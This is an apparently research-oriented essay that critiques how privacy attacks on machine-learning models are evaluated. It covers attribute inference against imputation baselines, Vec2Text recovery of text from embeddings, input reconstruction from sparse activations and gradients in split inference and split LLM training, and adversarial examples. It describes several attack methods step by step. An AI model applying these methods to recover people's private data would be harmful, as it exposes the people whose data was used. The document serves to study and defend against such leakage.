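Some researchers object that imputation is too strong a baseline, because real attackers rarely have good data about the population. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, distinguish an ideal imputer, whose records match the training data's distribution, from a practical one, whose records do not. They argue that beating the practical imputer is enough to demonstrate leakage. Their imputers learn from the class label, which avoids one mismatch in the earlier comparison.

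They also run a targeted version of the attack, in which the attacker queries the model with different values of the sensitive attribute, finds the groups where the model's confidence shifts most, and attacks only those groups. The table gives the better of CSMIA and a variant that uses only predicted classes. Each imputer has its own target groups, so the targeted rows may not compare the same people.

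| Data and targets | Better attack | Ideal imputer | Practical imputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (older census data), everyone | 70.6% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| Adult, chosen 10% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 65.2% |
| Census19, everyone | 62.6% | 65.4% | 63.0% |
| Census19, chosen 5% | 73.8% | 66.9% | 64.3% |
| Texas-100X, everyone | 61.5% | 59.3% | 51.6% |
| Texas-100X, chosen 10% | 69.7% | 66.8% | 49.0% |

The targeted attack beats even the ideal imputer on Census19 and Texas-100X, which is better evidence of leakage than any win over the practical imputer. On Texas-100X, the practical imputer is barely better than random guessing because the experimenters made the two sexes equally common. They also set the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the class separately for each group, and in Census19 it ranged from 0 in one state to −0.50 in another. An imputer could not have learned these artificial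 patterns from ordinary census data.

The practical imputer is also not matched to the attack, because CSMIA needs no outside records. A matched baseline would be an attacker with no records and some general knowledge. On the balanced Census19 attribute, marital status, that attacker scores at least 50%, and probably more by guessing that older people are married, so CSMIA's 62.6% is a gain of at most 12.6 points. Evaluators can avoid arguing over which attacker is "realistic" by giving the attack and the imputer the same records and varying the number, as Jayaraman and Evans did.

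### Leakage about a population and about a record

A model can help an attacker by revealing a general pattern, such as which patients tend to be Hispanic, or by revealing something it memorised about one patient. Running the attack on people outside the training data as well separates the two:

attack on members − imputer = (attack on non-members − imputer) + (attack on members − attack on non-members)

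The first bracket measures leakage about the population, and the second measures leakage about the record. The split assumes that members and non-members are equally easy to guess. The experimenter can check this by running the imputer on both.

Golob and colleagues measured the second bracket for synthetic and anonymised tables, with income above or below a threshold as the hidden attribute:

| How the table was made | People in the data | People outside it | Difference |
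|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression (drops rare records, publishes the rest) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM (a diffusion model) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (a statistical generator) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |

An attacker learns about the same amount about outsiders from all three tables, but the cell suppression and TabDDPM tables expose the people in the data much more than the Synthpop table does. Synthpop's 1.6 points are not statistically distinguishable from zero. For a released model, a control trained on other people's data similarly separates what the model reveals about people in its training data from what it reveals about outsiders. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) compares a target model with a baseline that has the same architecture and settings but a disjoint training set.

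Older results can change a lot under this test. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, re-examined a well-known 2014 attack by Fredrikson and colleagues on a model that sets doses of the drug warfarin. The attack improved precision by 22% over a baseline that used only each value's frequency, but by just 3% over the same attack on patients outside the training set. Francis and Wagner infer that Fredrikson and colleagues were wrong to call the model vulnerable. Their conclusion holds for leakage about individual records, but the attack on outsiders also used the model, so the remaining 19 points could partly reflect population facts that the attacker would not have known without it.

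The US Census Bureau had a similar dispute over its 2010 data. As Francis and Wagner recount, the bureau's John Abowd argued in 2021 that an attacker could infer people's race and ethnicity from published tables. Francis showed in 2022 that guessing that everyone belonged to their census block's majority group did better. Abowd and colleagues then excluded everyone who belonged to their block's majority group and found that they could still infer race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population.

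Jayaraman and Evans conclude that their white-box attack exploits only population patterns. Part of their evidence is that the neurons scored 0.49 on members and 0.48 on non-members in Texas-100X. But the models in that test were trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record, so a small gap would be likely anyway.

They also removed about 39 Hispanic patients who had been exposed by the neurons but not by the imputer, then retrained an ordinary model. About 23 were still exposed, so memorisation of their records cannot explain this. The other 15 or so may no longer have been exposed because their records were gone, or because retraining by itself changes the scores. About 11 other patients became exposed, so chance clearly plays a part. Retraining with all the records in place would have shown how much of the change was due to chance.

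Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, also found little leakage about records. Models vulnerable to membership inference gave attackers a negligible advantage in inferring members' missing attributes.

### Whether learning about the population is a harm

Ten privacy and cryptography researchers argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that population leakage should not count as a privacy violation. They give the example of a smoker. Medical studies show that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that his risk is high, even though the studies did not use his data and may be older than he is. Calling this inference a violation, they write, would "define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*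 (2022) makes the same objection to any measure that compares what an attacker knows with and without a release, and comparing an attack with imputation is such a measure.

Jayaraman and Evans reply that this argument works when the population facts are already public. A hospital's patient data may contain patterns that no outsider knows, and publishing a model trained on the data can reveal them. With 500 records, an attacker's precision in finding Hispanic patients rose from 0.39 to 0.52 when the attacker could read the model's neurons. Such a guess can harm a patient even if the model never memorised their record.

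Comparing members with non-members shows whether a data holder has protected the people who contributed data. Comparing the attack with an equally informed imputer shows how much publishing the model helps an attacker infer attributes of anyone, contributor or not. The distinction matters most for choosing a defence. Patients cannot prevent population leakage by withholding their records, and differential privacy does not target it. On Texas-100X, training with differential privacy lowered the neuron attack's precision with 500 records only from 0.52 to 0.48, a change about as large as the variation between runs. Restricting access to the weights would have stopped that attack, and the remaining black-box attack, used on its own, did no better than chance.

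## Recovering text from embeddings with and without feedback

Encoders are models that turn text into lists of numbers called embeddings, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. Search systems keep embeddings in databases, often on another company's servers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that an embedding often reveals the wording of the text, which many people assume it hides. The paper's attack, Vec2Text, recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of a word).

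The attacker has the embedding e of an unknown text and can submit other texts to the encoder φ, but cannot see its weights. The aim is to find a text whose embedding points in the same direction as e, which means a cosine similarity of 1. There are far too many texts to try them all, so the attacker trains two models to guide the search:

1. The attacker embeds a large collection of texts (5 million Wikipedia passages in the main experiment) and trains a first model to write each text from its embedding.
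2. The first model produces a guess x̂ for each training text, and the attacker embeds the guess to get ê = φ(x̂).
3. The attacker trains a second model, the corrector, to produce the true text from e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess.
4. For a victim's embedding, the attacker takes the first model's guess, embeds it, runs the corrector, embeds the result and repeats, for up to 50 rounds.

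In one of the paper's examples, the first guess gives the correct name for a German painter but the wrong birth date and birthplace, and its similarity to the target is 0.85. After three corrections, the guess matches the original word for word.

Recovering 92% of passages also required beam search, which keeps the b guesses closest to e, generates b revisions of each, and again keeps the closest b. With b = 8, the largest value in the paper, this takes up to 64 encoder queries per round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds. With a single guess per round, the attack recovered 40.6% of passages.

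### The feedback ablation

Morris and colleagues also trained a corrector that does not receive the embedding of its own guess. They ran it and the ordinary corrector for 50 rounds each, with one guess per round. Exact matches rose from 1.5% at the start to 52.0% with feedback, and reached 4.2% without it.

Both correctors edited the text 50 times, so repeated editing cannot explain the gap. If both started from the same 1.5%, adding a second model and editing repeatedly accounts for 2.7 points of the 50.5-point total gain, and feedback accounts for the other 47.8.

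The paper gives one set of training settings for all its models, with none specific to the no-feedback corrector. Each model starts from T5-base, a pretrained language model, has about 235 million parameters, trains for 100 epochs and decodes greedily, always choosing the most likely next token. The no-feedback corrector may be slightly smaller, however. The full corrector uses a separate small network to convert each of its three vectors (e, ê and e − ê) into 16 token-like inputs. For this encoder's 768-number embeddings, each network has about 10 million weights, so dropping ê and e − ê could remove about 8% of the model.

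That difference is unlikely to account for 47.8 points, and a moderate difference in training time probably would not either. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) retrained the full attack for half as many epochs. With beam search, the retrained model recovered 91.1% of passages, compared with 94.4% for the original model in the same test.

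The corrector already has the target embedding e and the words of its current guess. As far as the paper documents it, the ablation isolates the effect of also giving it the guess's embedding ê, both in training and when it runs. One caption calls the control "text-only", but the main text describes removing only ê. The ablation does not show whether ê or the difference e − ê matters more.

It also leaves the number of queries unequal, at about 50 with feedback and none without. Morris and colleagues partly address this with another baseline, where the first model generates several guesses and the attacker keeps the one closest to e. This recovered at most 1.0% of passages, but the paper does not give the number of guesses. A closer control would let the no-feedback corrector generate several revisions per round and use queries only to choose among them. The number of queries is also a practical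 concern, and *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) lists it as one of Vec2Text's main drawbacks, along with the need to train a new model for each encoder.

After 20 rounds with feedback, the attack recovered 51.6% of passages when it started from the first model's guess and 50.0% when it started from random tokens, so a better starting guess does not explain the result.

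The exact-match score makes the gap look larger than the difference in word accuracy. If errors in a 32-token passage were independent, 4.2% exact matches would correspond to about 91% accuracy per token, and 52.0% to about 98%. Real errors are not independent, but a modest improvement in accuracy per token can still produce a very large increase in exact matches.

### Feedback as computation

Strictly speaking, feedback gives the corrector no new information about the victim's text. The corrector already has the guess, and because the encoder is a fixed function, the guess fully determines ê. Without feedback, however, the corrector has to infer how the encoder would embed the guess. Feedback therefore makes the information in e more usable, in Xu and colleagues' sense of the term.

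A larger no-feedback corrector might learn to imitate the encoder and close part of the gap with a corrector that gets feedback. An ablation at one model size cannot rule this out. Morris and colleagues suggest training an imitation encoder and querying it during the attack, which would test how much the corrector needs the real one. The model in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) starts from a fully masked text and refines every position in parallel over several steps, without re-embedding its guess for feedback.

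### Reproducing the scores

The paper gives two different scores for what seems to be the same attack with 50 rounds and no beam search: 52.0% in the ablation and 40.6% in the main results. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, ran the released models on 1,000 passages per dataset and got 59.1%. They confirmed the headline result but could not match every number:

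| Encoder and text | Search | Original exact matches | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 50 rounds | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| GTR-base, Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 50 rounds, beam search | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages, 32 tokens | 50 rounds, beam search | 60.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages, about 81 tokens | 50 rounds, beam search | 8.0% | 8.1% |

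The fall from 60.9% to 4.8% comes from using a different attack model on the same encoder. Morris and colleagues did not release the model they had trained on 32-token passages, so Seputis and colleagues used one trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and this training did not suit the test.

Scores on other kinds of text were mostly lower than in the original experiments. On a biomedical collection, BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, was 8.6 instead of 22.8, but on a collection about climate claims it was 54.8 instead of 44.9. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original experiments used model versions with more training, and they found samples as small as 90 texts. They did not rerun the feedback ablation, so the 4.2% for the no-feedback corrector comes only from the original experiment. The three scores with feedback differ by up to 18.5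 points, still much less than the 47.8-point gap.

Zhuang and colleagues found a more serious flaw. The training set contained 50.7% of the Wikipedia passages in the validation set, so a model could have memorised them. When they removed the overlap, the original model's score fell only from 94.4% to 92.2%, which implies a score of about 96.5% on the overlapping passages. Memorisation helped a little, but the attack works nearly as well on passages outside the training set.

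### What the language model could guess

A language model's prior lets it guess likely text without any embedding, so the model may supply words that the embedding does not reveal. In an example from the attack's code repository, vec2text, 20 rounds with beam search recover the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. A model trained on web text has probably seen that sentence many times, so recovering it is weak evidence of leakage.

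The baseline for text recovery has to be a language model without the right embedding. The identity baseline used for embedding translation doesn't work here, because an embedding is not a guess at the text. One version trains the same models for the same number of steps but replaces every embedding with the same constant vector. With greedy decoding, the resulting model outputs the same text every time, so its exact-match score is the share of test texts identical to that output, which is close to zero for varied passages. The prior alone therefore cannot explain a score of 92%.

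Repeated text would change this. If one sentence made up 20% of a test set, an attacker without embeddings could score 20% by always guessing it. An attack with 40% exact matches would then have an advantage of only 0.25.

The other version gives the finished attack the embedding of a different passage and compares its output with the original passage. A good attack will mostly reconstruct the passage it was given, so the score measures how similar two passages in the test set are. Choosing a passage from the same category as the original, such as another medical question, keeps shared phrases from counting as leakage. But as with the denoiser's mismatched pairs, this version can do worse than an attack given no embedding.

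Neither baseline shows how much the prior contributes when the embedding is also available. An evaluator can measure this with pointwise V-information, which compares the probability a model gives the true text with and without the embedding. Suppose the embedding raises the probability of one text from 1 in 1,000 to one half, and that of another from 1 in 10²⁴ to one half. The embedding supplied about 9 bits for the first text and about 79 bits for the second, though each can count as one exact match.

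Research on decoding text from brain recordings shows how misleading a score can be without such a baseline. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested systems that try to reconstruct what someone is reading from EEG, electrical activity measured at the scalp. They trained and tested each model on EEG or random noise, in all four combinations. The table gives single-word BLEU scores for a system built on the language model BART:

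| Training input | Test input | Model continues from its own words | Model receives the correct previous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

The brain signal made no visible difference. Teacher forcing, which supplies the correct previous words, almost tripled the scores in every condition. Without it, a version built on T5 scored slightly higher with EEG than with noise (16.64 against 15.54), but the paper gives no confidence intervals. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) repeats later advice from the same researchers to test on noise with the same dimensions as the signal and to report confidence intervals. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) finds that some systems' output without teacher forcing is still too poor to assess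 meaningfully.

Vec2Text conditions on its own previous words, but its scores still depend heavily on the embedding. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to each number in the embeddings, BLEU fell to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only about 2%. A score that came mainly from the model's prior would have stayed high, as the EEG scores did.

Seputis and colleagues used OpenAI's ada-002 to embed leaked passwords at three difficulty levels, with 1,000 at each level. They recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. A language model without the embedding would almost never guess a particular hard password, so even 4% suggests that the embedding leaks the text. The attack on GTR-base recovered none, possibly because the attack model had less training data.

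The prior matters more when the attacker uses a stronger language model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a method by Kim and colleagues in which a pretrained large language model proposes sentences and the attacker scores them against the stolen embedding. A better language model could raise the attack's score even though the embedding leaks no more information.

### Commercial encoders

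Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on embeddings from two commercial encoders and GTR-base. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, with up to five rounds of correction and no beam search. Exact matches ignored capitalisation and surrounding spaces:

| Text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
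|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health-related texts are possible chatbot prompts, not patient records. Many follow common patterns, such as questions about the symptoms of a disease, which the language model may complete easily. Paraphrasing the general instructions kept their meaning but reduced exact matches for all three encoders, perhaps because the new wording was less predictable. Elaasar and Lopes did not run a baseline without embeddings or with shuffled ones, and they say they cannot separate the embedding's contribution from the prior.

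The missing baseline matters even more for BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. Every encoder scored above 87 out of 100 on every kind of prose, but unrelated English sentences can also score high on this measure. Running the attack with mismatched embeddings would provide the baseline and show how far the reported scores exceed it.

Predictable wording is a less likely explanation for the differences between encoders, because all three attacks were tested on the same texts and started from the same language model. Unequal training is a more serious concern. The selected first model for OpenAI's encoder had taken 136,772 training steps, compared with 34,194 for GTR-base. At the reported batch size of 640, those counts would mean about ten and two and a half passes through the data, respectively. They would also fit two passes each if the batches held about 130 and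 510 texts. In either case, the first model in the attack on OpenAI's encoder received four times as many updates, so the attack's 32.6-point lead on health-related instructions cannot be attributed to the embedding alone.

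## Reconstructing inputs from activations sent to a server

Split inference divides a neural network between a user's device and a server. The device runs the first layers on a photograph or a message and sends the activations to the server, which runs the rest. Whoever runs the server can try to reconstruct the input from the activations, much as an attacker can recover a text from its embedding, even though people often describe the arrangement as private because the input never leaves the device.

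Activations can take up more space than the input they came from, so some systems save bandwidth by sending only the largest values and treating the rest as zero. Several researchers have suggested that this sparsity also protects privacy, because the server receives less data. *Leveraging Sparsity for Privacy in Collaborative Inference* (2026) combined sparse activations with added noise and presented sparsity as a defence. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, the same group (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) then tested this idea by splitting a sparse activation into two parts and attacking each separately.

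### Sending the values and the positions separately

The two parts are the values the device keeps and their positions among all the activations. The main experiments use ResNet-18, a small image network, and TinyImageNet, a collection of 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. The device's layers turn each photograph into 8,192 numbers, arranged in 128 channels of 8×8 grids. Each channel responds to a different visual feature. The device keeps the largest 5%, or 409 numbers.

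If the device keeps a fraction ρ of the numbers and sends each value with b bits, the cost per original number is at most

H₂(ρ) + ρb

Averaged over all the numbers, the positions take H₂(ρ) bits, where H₂ is the binary entropy, and the values take ρb bits. With 5% of the numbers and 16 bits per value, the positions take 0.29 bits and the values take 0.80. The positions for a whole photograph fit into about 290 bytes.

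The attacker runs 100,000 other photographs through the device's layers and trains a decoder to reconstruct each photograph from the activations the server would receive. Hoefler and colleagues scored the results by SSIM, a measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures.

| What the server receives | Bits per number | Server's accuracy | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 16 | 53.1% | 0.559 |
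| Values at their true positions | 1.09 | 52.2% | 0.435 |
| True positions only | 0.29 | 49.8% | 0.428 |
| Positions shuffled in blocks | 0.29 | 18.6% | 0.295 |
| Values at random positions | 1.09 | 16.2% | 0.145 |
| Random positions only | 0.29 | 15.5% | 0.142 |

Four of these arms cover every combination of true or random positions, with or without values, so the effect of each change can be measured with and without the other. Replacing random positions with true ones raises the score by 0.286 without the values and 0.290 with them. Adding the values raises it by 0.003 at random positions and 0.007 at true ones. The positions account for more than 97% of the total gain, whichever change is made first.

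Like the denoiser trained on mismatched pairs, a decoder trained on squared error outputs the average image when its input is uninformative. The average photograph scores 0.145 here, so the lowest scores are above zero.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, found an early version of the same leak. They set every non-zero activation in one layer of AlexNet, an older image network, to the same value and passed the result to a decoder trained on ordinary activations. The reconstructions hardly changed, so almost all the information about the image was in the pattern of non-zero entries. Hoefler and colleagues instead trained a new decoder for each kind of input, which is fairer to the conditions with weaker results.

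However, their result does not show that the values are harmless, because moving a value to a random position also hides which feature it measured and where. Some systems use a fixed mask, which keeps the same positions for every photograph. The positions then reveal nothing, but the decoder can learn what each value refers to, and Hoefler and colleagues found that such a mask still leaks information. With a fixed mask, the unmodified server also reached only 11% accuracy at 3.2 bits per number, compared with 44% at 0.47 bits when positions were chosen afresh for each photograph.

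With a mask unrelated to the photograph, the server should pick the right class 0.5% of the time, since there are 200 equally common classes, but the table's accuracy column lists 15.5%. Either the accuracy figures are wrong or the random arm kept some signal, though the decoder recovered none, since its score of 0.142 is no better than the average photograph's.

### Matching decoders that take different inputs

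All the decoders share a trunk of 1.78 million parameters, which turns a set of 8×8 feature maps into a picture. An input head in front of the trunk varies with the data format. Every arm in the table supplies 8,192 numbers in the same layout, so these decoders are the same size (2.07 million parameters). They all trained for 12 epochs with the same settings.

Decoders of the same size may not be equally able to reconstruct inputs, as with the networks that reversed face anonymisation. Scattered values have no meaningful relation to their neighbours, so a convolutional decoder could fail on them even if they held useful information.

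Hoefler and colleagues therefore built two decoders for unordered values. One sorts the values and passes the list through fully connected layers. Sorting should lose no information, since the random placement is meant to leave only the values. The other, DeepSets, processes each value separately and then pools the results. The two decoders have 40.4 and 19.4 million parameters, at least nine times as many as the decoder for positions, but their reconstructions were no better than the average photograph (0.144 against 0.145).

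When the arms' inputs have different formats, their capacities can't be matched exactly. A sensible way to compare them is to give more capacity to the arm that is expected to lose. If it still loses, a shortage of parameters can't be the reason.

Poor training could still explain why the decoders failed. Hoefler and colleagues do not show that either decoder can reconstruct a photograph from even one kind of input, and a large, fully connected network may need different settings from a small convolutional one. They could have checked by training the first decoder, without the sorting step, on values from a fixed mask, which are known to leak. If it had succeeded, its failure on unordered values would be much more convincing.

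### What the shuffles remove

Shuffling the mask in blocks keeps the local arrangement of positions, and the decoder retains about half of its lead over random positions. Two stricter shuffles each remove one kind of information:

- The channel shuffle keeps the pattern of active cells within each channel but mixes up which channel each pattern belongs to. The score falls to 0.136.
- The spatial shuffle keeps the channels in place but moves the active cells around within each one. The score falls to 0.132.

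Both perform about as well as random positions. The decoder evidently needs information about which feature occurred where, not just a map of the picture's busy areas.

A third test is a reason for some caution about these low scores. A decoder given only the number of active cells in each channel scored 0.158. Shuffling a mask spatially within each channel preserves these counts, so an ideal decoder would do at least as well on the shuffled mask, but the real one scored only 0.132. Its convolutions may be too local to count across the whole grid. The difference is small, and the decoders minimise squared error, not SSIM, so it changes little here. In another study, the same problem could make shuffling look more destructive than it is.

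Hoefler and colleagues also changed the selection rule to keep the same number of cells in every channel, so the counts carried no information. Positions alone then scored 0.368, compared with 0.392 for positions and values together and 0.122 for values at random positions.

### An attack that scores the controls higher

*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) divides reconstruction attacks into those that train a decoder and those that use optimisation. An optimisation attack needs no other photographs. It starts from a grey or random image and repeatedly adjusts it to lower

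mismatch between its activations and the observed ones + λ × penalty for unnatural images

For values at known positions, Hoefler and colleagues measured the mismatch by squared error. For a bare mask there are no values to match, so they used

(average of the k largest activations outside the mask) − (average activation inside the mask)

Both attacks were tested on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 526 people, with the images shrunk to 48×48 pixels. The last column concerns identity and uses the decoder's reconstructions.

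| What the server receives | SSIM, optimisation | SSIM, decoder | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values at their true positions | 0.436 | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| True positions only | 0.076 | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Positions shuffled in blocks | 0.161 | 0.501 | 1.1% |
| Values at random positions | 0.154 | 0.290 | 1.1% |
| Random positions only | 0.143 | 0.276 | 0.6% |

The optimisation attack scores lower with the true positions than with any of the three controls. Every arm used the same architecture, number of steps and settings, so the comparison was well matched by the usual standards. Someone who ran only this attack would conclude that the positions contain no information about a face, but the decoder recovers almost as much from them as from the whole sparse activation.

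The formula for masks is probably at fault. Doubling every activation doubles the difference between the two averages, so once an image fits the mask, the attack can keep improving its score by exaggerating the features. No natural image fits a shuffled mask well, which may keep the attack closer to its grey starting point and, by accident, closer to the photograph. In the terms introduced by Xu and colleagues, the mask contains information that this attacker cannot use.

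A no-signal baseline, such as the average photograph, would have exposed the problem. On TinyImageNet, the optimisation attack scored 0.059 on the true positions, far below the average photograph's 0.145. Hoefler and colleagues point out that a decoder trained on just 100 photographs beats the attack, with 0.173. But that is only about 0.03 above the average photograph, so most of the decoder's lead over the attack requires no signal. With 100,000 photographs and the same number of training steps, the decoder reached 0.414.

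Optimisation works well when the server receives ordinary activations. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjusted the embeddings of a guessed text until its activations matched those the server received. Across ten language models and two datasets, average recall (the share of the original text recovered) was at least 92%. They also report accurate reconstructions from sparse activations, but the server still had the values in that case.

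Weak attack models have also led to underestimates of leakage from language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tried to recover text using only the choice of experts, 4 out of 32 in each of 24 layers. Earlier work with logistic regression had recovered little. Nuriyev and Kulp identified 63.1% of tokens with a small neural network and 91.2% with a transformer. The transformer processed the choices for 32 tokens together, while the small network processed them one token at a time, so part of the transformer's gain comes from having more input. Nuriyev and Kulp report no shuffled control, which would have helped separate the effect of more input from that of a stronger model.

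### People the decoder had not seen

Pixel similarity is a poor measure of whether a reconstruction identifies anyone. After a block shuffle, the decoder's faces still score 0.501, but they look generic. Hoefler and colleagues measured identity with FaceNet, a face recognition network, which compared each reconstruction with a gallery of 211 people, with one photograph of each. The gallery never contained the photograph under attack. A random guess would be right 0.47% of the time.

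FaceNet also revealed an effect that barely showed up in SSIM. With values at random positions, the right person was among the top five 11.6% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random positions without values and about 2.4% by chance. The values alone may therefore reveal a little about who is in the picture.

Another possible explanation for the 24.5% with true positions is that the decoder had learned these people's faces from other photographs in its training data and used the mask only to choose among them. To test this, Hoefler and colleagues trained the decoder on 60% of the people and drew both the attacked photographs and the gallery from the other 40%, dividing the people anew in each of five runs. The right person then came first 20.8% of the time, still about 44 times the chance rate.

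Memorised faces can therefore explain only a small part of the result. The 3.7-point drop may overstate that part, because the decoder also had about 40% fewer people to learn from. A tighter comparison would use a second decoder trained on the same number of photographs, including photographs of the attacked people.

Hoefler and colleagues hid some people from the decoder during training, but they trained the network on the device to recognise all 526 people, including the hidden ones. That network's activations may therefore distinguish the hidden people better than they would distinguish people it had not been trained on, and the users of a real system might well be in the latter group. Removing the same people from the training data of both networks would show how much this matters.

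### Gradients in split training

A server that also trains its layers needs gradients, which give an attacker a second signal. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, September 2026) examines such a system. The data's owner runs the first and last layers of a language model, and the server runs the layers in between. The owner sends the server compressed, noisy activations in messages of 80 rows, of which 32 represent real tokens and 48 are decoys. The owner then calculates the loss and sends back the gradient.

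The loss ignores the decoys, so their gradients are exactly zero. The server could tell real rows from decoys in all 4,096 messages of each of nine training runs. As with the sparse activations, the positions of the non-zero entries revealed the secret. The system had passed its original privacy test because that test covered only the activations.

Politis and Pappas also trained probes to predict the token corresponding to each row. One arm used the gradients, and another, which they call the forward arm, used the activations. The table gives each arm's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common token, which is 5% to 6%. The differences were calculated from the unrounded figures.

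| Run | Gradient arm (points) | Forward arm (points) | Difference | Gradient arm, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.19 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.01 |
| 43 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 44 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 45 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| 46 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| 47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 48 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 49 | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
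| 50 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

In five of the six exploratory runs (42 to 47), the gradient arm leads by at most 0.18 points. Politis and Pappas infer that most of the readable content is in the activations and that the gradient mainly reveals which rows are real. Their comparison omits the three replication runs, two of which have larger gaps. Over all nine runs, the average lead is 0.22 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.42. In four runs, the lead is smaller than the largest deviations in the shuffled-label column.

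Only the gradient arm has a control with shuffled labels. That control scores close to zero, so the gradient probe's success depends on real labels. If the forward arm scored 0.3 points with shuffled labels, its real effect would be about 0.4 points instead of 0.7, and the gradient's average lead would grow from 0.22 to about 0.5. It might equally score close to zero, as the gradient arm did. Until someone runs this control on the forward arm, the claim that most of the content is in the activations has less support than the claim that the gradients leak.

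The forward arm is also given information in advance about which rows are real. A server could learn that only from the gradient, so the forward arm has some of the gradient's information without using the gradient.

Neither arm uses both the activations and the gradient, so neither can show what the gradient adds. Politis and Pappas ran a joint arm on a version of the system that gives the server only four layers. They scored it by taking the upper confidence bound of its best probe and subtracting the score of a constant guess. In six defended runs, the joint arm scored 0.84 to 1.61 points higher than the activations alone. The design of Hoefler and colleagues suggests a useful control for this gain: keep the pattern of zero rows but fill the other rows with gradients from a different message. Any remaining gain would come from knowing which rows are real.

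The same study has a safeguard against ill-suited attackers that the work on sparse activations lacks. One probe found nothing in the defended activations, so Politis and Pappas tried it on undefended ones from the same split, where it beat the constant guess by about 24 points. It found almost nothing in undefended activations from another experiment, so a successful test on one representation is weak evidence about another. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) allow a defence to pass only if an attack of the same family has succeeded without it.

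A month after the first study, *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) reported a better-matched comparison on an undefended GPT-2. The attacker rebuilds a text from left to right, considering 32 candidate tokens at each position and keeping the two partial texts whose activations best match the observed ones. In one arm, all the candidates come from the activations, while in the other, half come from the gradient.

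The attack recovered 94.20% of tokens using activations alone and 97.38% when it also used candidates suggested by the gradient, a gain of 3.17 points (95% interval 2.72 to 3.64). The share of 32-token passages recovered without error rose from 13.71% to 37.77%. In two controls, the attack recovered 93.91% of tokens when the gradient came from a different document and 93.89% when random tokens replaced the gradient's suggestions. Both controls do slightly worse than activations alone because half of their candidates are useless. The attack also recovers 93.9% with only 16 candidates, all from the activations.

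*LLM-Attack Suite* acknowledges that the arms have equal numbers of candidates but use unequal computation, because ranking tokens by the gradient takes extra work. That extra work probably doesn't explain the gain, since the wrong gradient needs the same ranking and gives no benefit. But these results can't replace the control missing from the September study. In that study's nine runs, neither the gradient arm nor the forward arm beat a constant guess by more than about 1.5 points, while an attacker on the undefended GPT-2 could read most of the text without any gradient.

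## Adversarial examples compared at equal numbers of steps

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Given a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for an image x′ that f labels wrongly, with no pixel differing from x by more than a limit ε. The usual method starts from x and repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x_t), y)))

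L is the classifier's loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each step changes every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and "clip" keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. A common setting is ten steps with ε = 16 and α = 1.6, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

To make adversarial examples, the attacker uses the budget to optimise the input rather than to train an attack model. A new attack may therefore beat an old one only because it takes more gradient steps.

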